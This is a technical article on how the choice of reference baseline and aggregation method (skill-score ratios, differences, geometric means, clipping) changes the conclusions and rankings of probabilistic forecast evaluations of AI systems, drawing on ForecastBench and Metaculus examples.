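# How the Choice of Reference Baseline Changes What Probabilistic Evaluations of AI Conclude

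## What a reference baseline is and where it enters an evaluation

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of an uncertain event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a curve of probabilities over next year's inflation rate. Once the outcome is known, an evaluator can score the forecast. The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. An average Brier score of 0.08 could come from a skilled forecaster on hard questions or a lazy one on easy questions. To tell which, the evaluator has to work out what someone with no information, or with only a table of past frequencies, would have scored on the same questions. That person's forecast is the reference baseline, or baseline.

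How good a Brier score is depends heavily on the questions. Answering 50% to everything gives a score of 0.25. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, prediction markets improved on that by only 0.04 on a set of sports questions, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, improved on it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical ones. So a score of 0.20 would be slightly better than the markets' score on the sports questions but much worse than the forecasters' score on Metaculus.

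### The scores

For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the stated probability and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

$$(p-y)^2,$$

averaged over questions. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

The error is squared because a simpler rule can reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a die, using a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, where higher scores are better. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who states 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who states 5% scores 0.80. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because its expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as $S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$,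 where $S(P,Q)$ is the expected penalty for reporting $P$ while believing $Q$. The rule is strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the minimum.

A line of algebra confirms that the Brier score qualifies. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term vanishes only at $p=q$. The second is noise that no forecaster can remove, and it will matter below.

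The log score is $\ln p(y)$, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. An 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. Higher is better in this form, but much of the literature, including Waghmare and Ziegel, negates the score and minimises it. The log score penalises confident mistakes heavily. By Metaculus's figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. For a forecast of a number, the score uses the probability density at the observed value instead of a probability.

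Forecasts of numbers also have a score of their own, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the value is at or below $x$, and the indicator is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. The formula in effect adds the Brier scores for every question of the form "will it be $x$ or less?" Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the quantity. If the answer is 5, a forecast that spreads probability evenly from 0 to 10 has a CRPS of 0.83, and one that spreads it evenly from 4 to 6 has a CRPS of 0.17. If the answer is 9, the narrow forecast does worse, with 3.67 against 2.43 for the wide one.

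The log score and the CRPS can rank the same forecasters differently. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, describe two forecasters who each give a 35% probability to a football match having two goals. When the match does have two goals, their log scores are identical, but the forecaster whose remaining probability lies closer to two gets a better CRPS.

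### Calibration and informativeness

Proper scores combine two qualities, calibration and informativeness. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Informativeness is how concentrated a forecast is compared with a background distribution that represents knowing nothing. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) use "sharpness" for concentration alone, without comparison to a background, and stress that it depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes.

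A forecast can be calibrated without being concentrated, and vice versa. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who gives 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells the residents nothing new (Brier score 0.21). One who gives 0% every morning is maximally concentrated but badly calibrated (0.30). A third forecaster can identify the half of days on which rain is impossible, and correctly gives 0% on those days and 60% on the rest. These forecasts are both calibrated and concentrated, and they score 0.12.

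Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting in which one forecaster knew the current state of the weather and another always issued the same long-run distribution. The standard calibration check could not distinguish between them.

Cooke's Classical Model, a method from research on expert judgment, scores calibration and informativeness separately, and only the informativeness score uses a baseline. Experts give ranges for quantities whose true values the analyst already knows. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes the calibration score as the p-value of a test of whether the true values fall inside the experts' ranges as often as they should. The informativeness score compares each expert's distribution with the baseline, a flat background distribution over an interval the analyst constructs. The product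 of the two scores helps set each expert's weight, so the choice of interval can change the weights without affecting the calibration scores.

### From a score to a skill score

With proper scores the baseline usually enters by division or subtraction. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general skill score as the improvement over the baseline divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. For scores where zero is perfect, such as the Brier score and the CRPS, it simplifies to

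$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

A perfect system scores 1, a system that matches the baseline scores 0, and there is no lower bound. The difference form is $S_{\text{baseline}} - S_{\text{system}}$, which is positive when the system is better than the baseline.

Now take one forecaster with a Brier score of 0.08 and compare the same forecasts with three baselines:

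| Baseline | Its Brier score | Difference | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.68 |
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| Market price | 0.077 | −0.003 | −0.04 |

The forecaster looks excellent against the first baseline, fair against the second, and slightly worse than the third, the market price, which anyone could have copied. The middle row is an ordinary case, since answering 11% every time scores 0.10 if about 11% of the events happen.

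The numbers above are invented, but ForecastBench provides real ones. In this benchmark, language models and people forecast real events, some of which are also traded on prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, computed that the market price on the day forecasts were due scored 0.0767 over 3,175 ForecastBench questions. On the 57 resolved market questions that superforecasters had answered (people picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments), the market scored 0.1003 and the superforecasters 0.0830, which gives the superforecasters a skill score of 0.17 relative to the market. Comparing their 0.0830 with the market's 0.0767 from the larger pool would give a skill score of −0.08, which is meaningless because the two figures come from different sets of questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of situations.

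The ratio has weaknesses that the difference lacks. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a skill score of 1 requires knowing every outcome in advance, which is often impossible. In the rainy town, if nobody can improve on forecasts of 60% and 0%, the highest expected skill against the base rate is $1 - 0.12/0.21$, or about 0.43. A reader who saw 0.43 might think that more than half of the possible improvement remained, when none did. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid this problem by having models forecast simulated worlds. They rerun each world 1,000 times to estimate the true probability $q$, and score only the avoidable part of the error, $(p-q)^2$. This is rarely possible for real events, because they happen only once.

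Wheatcroft also shows that the ratio is biased in small samples. If two point forecasters make random errors that are equally large on average, and their mean squared errors are compared over $N$ questions, the expected skill score is $1 - N/(N-2)$ rather than zero. With ten questions, a forecaster exactly as good as the baseline has an expected skill score of −0.25. The difference between the two mean squared errors correctly averages zero. The ratio can't be used for log scores of continuous quantities, because a density has no upper limit and a perfect score would be infinite.

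Metaculus uses the difference form for its Baseline score, which subtracts the log score of a flat forecast from the forecaster's log score and rescales the result. An 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't.

Some scoring scales have a baseline built in. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed one such scale, the Brier Index, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* in March 2026. The index is $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, so constant 50% forecasts score 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. A score above 50 therefore means "better than a coin flip", regardless of how the base rate or the market would have scored. They call the index strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A commenter questioned this, and the objection seems right because the index falls linearly with the absolute error on a single question, which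 rewards forecasters for rounding their beliefs to 0 or 1.

### Kinds of baseline

Weather forecasters usually pick a baseline that takes no effort or expertise to produce, as EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores* describes. AI evaluations use a wider range of baselines, some of which rely on a great deal of other people's work.

| Baseline | The forecast | What it assumes is known already |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equal probability for every outcome, or a flat curve over a range | The list of outcomes, or the ends of the range |
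| Log-uniform | Equal probability for each order of magnitude in a range | The ends of the range, and that the quantity is positive |
| Climatology | The historical frequency or distribution | Past outcomes of comparable events |
| Persistence or a simple model | The latest value continues, or a basic formula extends it | The current state, plus a rule for how it changes |
| Market price | The probability implied by current trading | Whatever the traders know |
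| Other forecasters | Their individual forecasts, or an average or median | Whatever those forecasters know |
| Earlier model | The forecasts of a previous system | Whatever that system learned or could look up |

The table lists baselines roughly from least to most information, but those with more information aren't always harder to beat. A thinly traded market can do worse than a good base rate, and persistence is hard to beat for something that seldom changes.

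### What a change of baseline can alter

The choice of baseline can change even the most basic conclusion, whether a system has any skill. Lee and colleagues put 983 questions about simulated cities to 24 language models, and 23 of the models had skill when measured against a constant 50%, but only 17 did when measured against the base rate. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared four AI systems on ForecastBench questions with a baseline that uses no language model, only market prices and historical frequencies. All four scored at least 69 on the Brier Index, far above a coin flip's 50. But the baseline scored 69.9, and only Murphy's own system beat it by a statistically significant margin. Two of the others had answered only half the questions, so their tests were less likely to detect a small advantage.

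The size of a lead is even easier to move. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model on ForecastBench. They described the gap of 0.02 in several ways. With the superforecasters as the baseline, the model's score was 25% worse. With constant 50% as the baseline, the skill scores were 68% and 60%, which sounds much closer. And with an earlier model as the yardstick, the gap was smaller than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. All of these are correct descriptions of the same two numbers. (The standings have since changed: in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several AI systems statistically level with the superforecasters,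 whose forecasts dated from 2024.)

The order of systems is much more stable. Suppose a rival with a Brier score of 0.09 joins the three-baseline example. It trails by 0.04 in skill against the coin flip, 0.10 against the base rate and 0.13 against the market price. The order stays the same because each baseline is a single number applied equally to both systems. In the difference form, the gap is 0.01 against every baseline. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if both systems answered the same questions and the evaluator averages the scores before dividing by the baseline's. Changing the scoring rule, however, can change the order. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is.

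## When a new baseline can change a ranking and when it cannot

Suppose that several systems answer the same questions and that lower scores are better. Write $\bar S_A$ and $\bar S_B$ for the average scores of systems A and B, and $\bar S_0$ for the baseline's average on those questions. In the difference form, A's lead over B is

$$(\bar S_0 - \bar S_A) - (\bar S_0 - \bar S_B) = \bar S_B - \bar S_A,$$

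and in the ratio form it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\bar S_A}{\bar S_0}\right) - \left(1 - \frac{\bar S_B}{\bar S_0}\right) = \frac{\bar S_B - \bar S_A}{\bar S_0}.$$

The baseline cancels out of the first line. In the second it remains as a positive divisor, so it can change the size of the lead but can't reverse it. The system with the lower average score ranks first in both forms, whatever the baseline.

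The proof holds even if the baseline is inaccurate or its forecast varies between questions. A market price might be 2% on one question and 90% on the next, but it still has a single average score. In effect, the baseline is one more forecaster in the table. Replacing it moves the zero point, which can change which systems score above zero but not their order.

In the difference form, subtracting the baseline on each question and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then subtracting. Ratios don't have this property, which explains several of the exceptions below.

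### The check on ForecastBench

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a preprint from June, states the result for market prices. It examines the "edge", the market's Brier score minus the model's, which a benchmark designer might publish to try to show which models have information the market price lacks. Vaticinus Research discloses that it develops forecasting systems, but that matters little for this result, which consists of algebra and a calculation on public data.

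The check used 25 rounds of ForecastBench from July 2024 to May 2026, with 370,972 forecasts on resolved market questions from 342 configurations (a configuration is a model with a particular prompt). Every configuration in a round answered the same questions, so the panel was balanced. If the algebra holds, a configuration's edge plus its Brier score equals the market's Brier score, which is the same for every configuration in the round. The sums varied by no more than about $6 \times 10^{-17}$, which is rounding error, and the rankings by edge and by Brier score were identical in all 25 rounds. An algebraic identity could hardly have failed, so the check mainly confirms that the panels were balanced.

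The round of July 2024 illustrates how little the edge adds to a leaderboard. The market's Brier score was 0.069, better than that of all 130 configurations, so every edge was negative. The best was GPT-4o's, at −0.03, and GPT-4o had the market price in its prompt, as did 13 of the next 14. A reader who took the edge column for a ranking of independent insight would have been looking at a ranking of price-copying. (Measuring what a model adds beyond the price takes a different statistic.)

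People usually answer different questions from one another, which makes the panel unbalanced, and then the ranking can change. Among 23 superforecasters who had each answered between 20 and 56 market questions, the correlation between the edge ranking and the Brier ranking was only 0.358. Two of them show why:

| Forecaster | Brier score (rank) | Edge over the market (rank) | Market's Brier score on the same questions |
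|---|---|---|---|
| F15 | 0.100 (15th) | 0.071 (1st) | 0.171 |
| F04 | 0.050 (4th) | 0.003 (20th) | 0.053 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. The market did badly on the questions F15 answered and well on those F04 answered. Neither ranking compares the two people fairly, because the Brier ranking favours whoever had easy questions and the edge ranking favours whoever had questions the market got wrong.

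The usual remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each question. Let $S_{fi}$ be forecaster $f$'s score on question $i$, and fit

$$-S_{fi} = \mu + \alpha_f + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{fi},$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the forecaster's skill, $\gamma_i$ is how easy the question was, $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{fi}$ is noise. Now add the market's score on question $i$ to both sides. The left side becomes the edge. On the right, the market's score depends only on the question, so $\gamma_i$ absorbs it and $\alpha_f$ doesn't change. Vaticinus Research fitted the model both ways, and the estimates of $\alpha_f$ agreed to within about $10^{-15}$. F15 came sixth and F04 tenth in both versions. So once the evaluator has adjusted for difficulty in this way, the baseline again has no influence on the order. Other adjustments for unbalanced panels exist, with assumptions of their own.

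### Averaging skill scores by group

Evaluators often divide questions into groups, compute a skill score for each group and average the results. This stops the group with the largest errors from dominating, but it also makes each group's weight depend on the baseline.

Take two models and two equally large groups of questions. Model A has a Brier score of 0.15 on the hard questions and 0.01 on the easy ones. Model B has 0.19 and 0.005. Their raw averages are 0.080 and 0.0975, so A is ahead. Now compare them with two baselines that perform equally on the hard questions (0.25) but differently on the easy ones (0.01 or 0.05):

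| How the evaluator combines the groups | Baseline on easy questions | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two skill scores | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | B |
| Average the two skill scores | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.57 | A |
| One minus the geometric mean of the ratios | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.38 | B |
| One minus the geometric mean of the ratios | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.72 | B |
| Average the raw scores, then compute skill | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.25 | A |
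| Average the raw scores, then compute skill | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 | A |

The winner changes between the first two rows, although both models' forecasts stay the same. Against the stronger baseline, A's skill on the easy questions is 0 and B's is 0.50. Against the weaker baseline, their skills are 0.80 and 0.90, so B's lead shrinks from 0.50 to 0.10. A leads by 0.16 on the hard questions with either baseline.

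Writing out the average over $G$ groups shows what is going on. With $S_g$ for the system's score in group $g$ and $S_{0g}$ for the baseline's,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\left(1 - \frac{S_g}{S_{0g}}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{S_{0g}}\,S_g .$$

This is an average of the raw scores, each weighted by the reciprocal of the baseline's score. An error on the easy questions counts 25 times as much as an equal error on the hard ones with the first baseline, and 5 times as much with the second. A's advantage on the hard questions (0.04) is eight times B's advantage on the easy ones (0.005), so A wins whenever easy errors count less than eight times as much as hard ones.

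The same weighting occurs in evaluations outside forecasting. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), a paper on optimising skills for language models, averages percentage improvements across 19 model-benchmark pairs. It reports average improvements of 36.1% over one comparison method and 83.0% over another, and warns that a pair with a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change.

Scales with two reference points work similarly. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a leaderboard that rescales each benchmark before averaging, so that random guessing scores zero and a perfect score is 100. On a test with two answer options, guessing gets 50% right, so one extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 points on the new scale. With four options it is worth 1.33. The rescaling therefore gives more weight to accuracy gains on tests with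 fewer options. This weighting may be sensible, but it makes the leaderboard's order depend partly on how many answer options each test has.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

The third and fourth rows of the table use a geometric mean. For two ratios, this is the square root of their product, and it puts B first against either baseline. The reason is that the geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means:

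$$\sqrt{\frac{S_1}{S_{01}}\cdot\frac{S_2}{S_{02}}} = \frac{\sqrt{S_1 S_2}}{\sqrt{S_{01} S_{02}}}.$$

The baseline is again a single divisor that all systems share, so A's geometric mean error here is about 26% higher than B's whichever baseline is used.

The argument for this method comes from computer engineering, where people compare machines by how long they take to run test programs. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean instead. In one of their examples, processor X takes 20 time units on one program and 40 on another, while processor Y takes 10 and 80. The first program makes up 60% of the workload. Relative to X, Y's times are 0.5 and 2, with a weighted average of 1.1, so Y looks slower. Relative to Y, X's times are 2 and 0.5, with a weighted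 average of 1.4, so now X looks slower. The geometric mean, with the same weights, ranks Y as faster whichever processor is the baseline.

In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". The weighted average time is 28 units on X and 38 on Y, so a user with this workload would wait longer for Y. (Fleming and Wallace also recommended the arithmetic mean for raw times, and used this example to illustrate it.) Smith also describes two computers running the same pair of programs. One takes 1 and 1,000 seconds, and the other takes 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, although the first takes 1,001 seconds in total and the second takes 110. Smith advised adding up the times first and normalising afterwards, if at all.

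Smith's advice looks right for Brier scores. They are all on the same scale, so an error of 0.04 is as large on a hard question as on an easy one. The geometric mean gives halving a tiny error the same weight as halving a large one, so it ranks B higher. An evaluator might want this if, for instance, the easy questions concern rare disasters and the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters a great deal. The evaluator should then choose the geometric mean deliberately, as a judgment about the value of different errors. Averaging the raw scores first is also independent of the baseline, so that independence is no reason to prefer the geometric mean.

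Errors in forecasts of numbers are harder to combine, because they may be in degrees, kilometres per hour or dollars. Adding them up makes little sense, and converting kilometres to metres would give one group a thousand times more weight. A change of units multiplies every system's errors in a group by the same factor, so it doesn't change a ranking by geometric mean, just as changing the baseline doesn't. This is a good reason for the geometric mean's popularity in benchmarks that mix many kinds of data. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses it to combine 100 forecasting tasks from areas such as energy and retail.

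The choice of mean can also change how large a lead appears. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the course of language-model training runs, gives an example with two runs. The forecaster's error is 0.25 times the baseline's on one and 1.5 times on the other. The geometric mean of these ratios is 0.61, which gives a skill score of 0.39. The arithmetic mean would be 0.875, which would give a skill score of 0.125.

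### One question at a time

The smallest group is a single question. *Kairosis* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts that people make at different times, computes a skill score for each question and then averages the scores. With Brier scores, the weight on a question then oddly depends on its outcome. If the baseline gives an event 5% and it doesn't happen, the baseline scores 0.0025 and the question's weight is 400. If the event does happen, the baseline scores 0.9025 and the weight is about 1.1.

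Suppose there are ten such questions and one of the events happens. One forecaster says 10% every time, which is exactly right, and another says 2%:

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Skill from averaged scores | Average of ten skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.03 | −2.69 |
| 2% | 0.0964 | −0.04 | 0.75 |

The perfectly calibrated forecaster has the better Brier score but does very badly in the last column. A forecast of 10% against a baseline of 5% loses 3 points of skill each time the event doesn't happen and gains 0.10 when it does. The averaged skill score is no longer proper, so a forecaster who knew the formula would have good reason to misreport. *Kairosis* accepts that skill scores generally shouldn't serve as rewards in competitions, but defends them for comparing forecasts after the fact. The example suggests they can mislead there too, at least when computed one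 question at a time.

The code for the S2S AI Challenge, a 2021 contest in predicting temperature and rainfall several weeks ahead, originally computed a skill score for each forecast date and then averaged the results. After a complaint that this calculation made no sense, the organisers changed the code in October 2021 to average the scores before dividing by climatology's score.

Dividing by something other than a baseline's score can have similar effects. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* ranked 26 methods in ten settings by their average absolute error and then by other measures. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Ranking by absolute error at the end of each run gave nearly the same order, with τ at least 0.82 in every setting. Ranking by relative error at the same point, which divides each error by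 the size of the quantity, agreed less, with τ averaging 0.77 and falling to 0.24 in the worst setting.

### Small samples

The bias Wheatcroft describes in the ratio form has the same source. Suppose two equally good forecasters have scores of 0.1 and 0.2 in one month and 0.2 and 0.1 in the next. With the second forecaster as the baseline, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25 and give an average skill score of −0.25. With the first as the baseline, the average skill score is also −0.25, so each forecaster appears worse than the other. The differences between their scores are −0.1 and 0.1, which average zero.

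Wheatcroft also used a simulation to test whether probabilistic scores have the bias. For each question, the simulation drew two probabilities at random, gave one to each forecaster, and picked one of the two as the true probability of the event, so neither forecaster had an advantage. The skill-score forms of the Brier and log scores were still biased in finite samples, but the score differences showed no bias. A significance test on the skill score would therefore find the baseline superior too often.

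More data reduces the bias only if the evaluator pools it. For squared errors, the expected skill score of one forecaster measured against an equally good one goes from −0.25 with ten questions to −0.002 with a thousand. But if the evaluator splits the thousand questions into a hundred groups of ten and averages the hundred skill scores, the average varies little but its expected value is still −0.25. The geometric mean of the groups' score ratios does better, because the logarithm of the ratio averages zero by symmetry when the forecasters are equally good.

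This bias doesn't change rankings if every system answers the same questions and the evaluator averages the scores before dividing by the baseline's average, because all the systems then share the same denominator, whether chance made it high or low. It does affect conclusions about whether a system has skill. The bias disappears when the baseline's score doesn't depend on chance. Always answering 50%, for example, gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25 on every question, so skill scores against that baseline are unbiased at any sample size.

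Wheatcroft's remaining objection is that skill scores are often hard to interpret. If a forecaster's average absolute error is 3 degrees and the baseline's is 4, a skill score of 0.25 means the forecasts are 25% closer to the truth. A 25% reduction in squared error is harder to interpret, and a 25% reduction in a log score is harder still. The difference between two log scores is clearer, because it can be read as bits of information gained and converted into how much more probability the forecaster typically gave to what happened than the baseline did. Wheatcroft concludes that evaluators are often better off reporting raw scores. This is convincing for log scores, but a difference in Brier scores has no such natural reading, and a ratio at least gives some idea of scale. There is therefore a case for printing the system's score and the baseline's side by side so that readers can compute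 the difference or the ratio.

### Missing forecasts and different baselines

The choice of baseline can affect a ranking when evaluators use the baseline to fill in missing forecasts. When a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, Shchur and colleagues give it the error of their baseline, Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. The ratio of the model's error to the baseline's is then 1. With a stronger baseline, the failed model would get a lower error and could overtake a rival that completed the task with a mediocre result. Evaluators can avoid this by filling gaps with a number that doesn't depend on the baseline, such as slightly more than the worst competitor's error.

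The proof also fails if systems have different baselines. Suppose one team reports a Brier score of 0.10 against a baseline of 0.20, and another reports 0.09 on the same questions against a baseline of 0.12. Their skill scores are 0.50 and 0.25, so the less accurate system ranks higher. This happens easily when each team picks its own baseline or measures progress from its own previous model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which rescales benchmark results between a weaker and a stronger reference model, cautions that its aggregate scores are directly comparable only when the references are the same.

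The same baseline model can also perform differently for different groups of people. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict health characteristics from phone and watch data. One model, MultiRocket, has a skill score of 12.8% among women and 5.6% among men. Each score is measured against a linear model's performance in the same group. The scores therefore don't show that MultiRocket is more accurate for women, because the linear model may be less accurate for them.

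### Clipping

A single error of zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the system looks perfect no matter how it did elsewhere. Shchur and colleagues therefore clip the ratios, replacing anything below 0.01 with 0.01 and anything above 100 with 100. They note that the ranking is independent of the baseline only while all ratios stay inside these bounds.

Clipping can make the ranking depend on the baseline. Suppose that A's ratios on two tasks are 0.005 and 1, and B's are 0.01 and 0.8. Without clipping, A is ahead because its geometric mean is lower, at 0.071 against 0.089. Clipping at 0.01 raises A's first ratio to 0.01 and its mean to 0.1, which puts B ahead. If a new baseline's error on the first task is half as large, the first ratios double to 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B. Neither ratio then needs clipping, and A is ahead again.

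Schuetz and colleagues checked for this in their own benchmark, which uses the same formula. For each of three kinds of task, they tried three baselines and three sets of clipping bounds, making 27 combinations. The best model and the top three were the same every time. The geometric mean guarantees a fixed order when nothing is clipped, so this in effect tested only clipping, which was rare. At the usual bounds, it affected none of the ratios in one kind of task, 0.17% in another and 1.8% in the third. The results are little evidence of how rankings would behave under arithmetic averaging.

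### Counting wins over the baseline

Some evaluations report how many systems beat the baseline. A new baseline leaves the systems in the same order but moves the line between passing and failing, so the count can change completely. For example, *Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2023) compares weekly forecasts by students in a Karlsruhe university course with simple benchmarks for the German stock index, temperature and wind speed. Most of the students did worse than the stock index benchmark, but many of the same students beat the one for wind speed.

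The stock benchmark used the distribution of returns over the previous 1,000 days and was reasonably well calibrated. The wind benchmark used the raw output of a weather model and was badly overconfident. At the shortest horizon, its 50% ranges contained the true wind speed only 7.7% of the time. The counts therefore reflect the quality of the benchmarks at least as much as the students' performance.

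Counting the questions or places where a system beats the baseline is riskier, because a new baseline can then change the order of systems. Suppose that lower scores are better, and that C scores 0.09 on each of three questions while D scores 0.02, 0.02 and 0.12. Against a baseline of 0.10, C wins three times and D twice. Against a baseline of 0.08, D still wins twice but C never wins. In the AI Weather Quest, a forecasting contest, ECMWF (the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts) publishes the percentage of places where forecasts beat climatology, along with skill scores that also reflect the size of the wins.

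Win rates have a related problem because they use the other systems in the benchmark as the baseline. Shchur and colleagues point out that win rates change whenever a new model joins the benchmark, and that they ignore the size of each win.

### How often rankings change in practice

A new baseline can change a ranking, but this needn't happen often. The Karlsruhe instructors compared three ways of combining results from 15 categories (three quantities at five time horizons). The official method added up each student's ranks. The second added up skill scores, which lets the baseline set the weights. The third added up raw scores, even though these mixed degrees with kilometres per hour. Among 21 forecasters, every pair of the resulting rankings had a correlation of at least 98.4%.

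Even so, the forecaster who came second by ranks and by skill scores came first by raw scores. But the top two were hard to separate. When Bracher and colleagues resampled the weeks of the course 10,000 times and applied the official method, the actual winner won 48.5% of the simulated seasons and the runner-up won 31.8%.

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) averaged ratios of scores between pairs of forecasting models and found no substantive difference between arithmetic and geometric means. This is expected when the ratios are all fairly close to 1. Ratios of 0.9 and 1.1 have an arithmetic mean of 1 and a geometric mean of 0.995, whereas for 0.1 and 10 the means are 5.05 and 1. The ranking is most likely to change when the baseline is nearly perfect on some groups of questions and poor on others, and the systems are good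 at different groups. Both conditions are likely in a benchmark that mixes near-certain questions with open ones.

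## Uniform and log-uniform backgrounds

The simplest baseline gives 50% to each answer on a yes-or-no question, $1/N$ to each answer on a question with $N$ options, and an even spread of probability over a range for a numerical answer. It needs no data, so evaluators can use it for events with no track record. Somebody still has to choose the list of options or the ends of the range, and that choice affects how skilled the forecasters look. In Cooke's Classical Model, it can also change which expert gets the most weight.

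### What "chance" means on a yes-or-no question

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Guessing at random is worse. If a guesser picks a probability evenly from 0 to 1, the expected Brier score is

$$\int_0^1 (p-y)^2\,dp = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

whether or not the event happens. This is 0.25 plus the variance of the guesses, which is 1/12. Someone who tosses a coin and then states either 0% or 100% averages 0.5. All three could pass for "chance", and a system with a Brier score of 0.28 has a skill score of 0.16 against random guessing but −0.12 against a constant 50%.

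*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents forecast prediction-market questions, marks the random guesser's score of about 1/3 as a reference line in explaining its scoring. It also cites Schoenegger and Park (2023), who found that GPT-4 did not significantly beat a constant 50% on questions from a live tournament. A model that failed to significantly beat a constant 50% could still beat random guessing by 0.08.

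Even the stricter version of chance, a constant 50%, is not very informative when questions are hard. Metaculus analysed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI after critics had called its forecasters' performance "near chance". The community forecast, a time-weighted median, had a Brier score of 0.207, which is a skill score of 0.17 against a constant 50%. Metaculus then simulated outcomes as if the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. A small lead over 50% can therefore come from hard questions as well as from poor forecasting, and comparing forecasts with a flat baseline doesn't show which is responsible.

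### The Baseline score

The Baseline score on Metaculus extends the comparison with chance to other kinds of question. Let $p(y)$ be the probability or density a forecast gave to what happened, and $b(y)$ the flat baseline's. The score is

$$100\times\frac{\ln p(y)-\ln b(y)}{c}.$$

| Question | Flat baseline $b$ | Divisor $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.5 | $\ln 2$ |
| $N$ options | $1/N$ | $\ln N$ |
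| A number, both ends of the range closed | 1 | 2 |
| A number, one end open | 0.95 | 2 |
| A number, both ends open | 0.9 | 2 |

The first two divisors make a perfect forecast worth 100 points. Metaculus chose the divisor of 2 empirically, so that numeric questions would average roughly the same score as yes-or-no questions. For numeric questions, density is calculated with the range scaled to a width of 1, so a flat forecast has a density of 1 whatever the units. If an end of the range is open, the answer can fall beyond it, and the baseline gives that outcome a 5% probability.

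Metaculus calls the flat forecast "pretty easy to beat" and tells users to expect many solidly positive scores even on difficult questions. As of November 2023, the average score was +13 for both yes-or-no and numeric questions. A forecaster would earn that score by giving 55% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question, or by giving the correct number 1.3 times the density that the flat forecast gives it. These averages somewhat understate the quality of the forecasts, because a user's score counts as zero for the time a question was open before their first forecast.

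The list of options can inflate the score. Suppose two answers are plausible and a forecaster gives each 50%. On a two-option question this earns 0 points. If the question's author adds six options that everyone knows to be hopeless, the same forecast earns

$$100\times\frac{\ln 0.5-\ln 0.125}{\ln 8}\approx 67.$$

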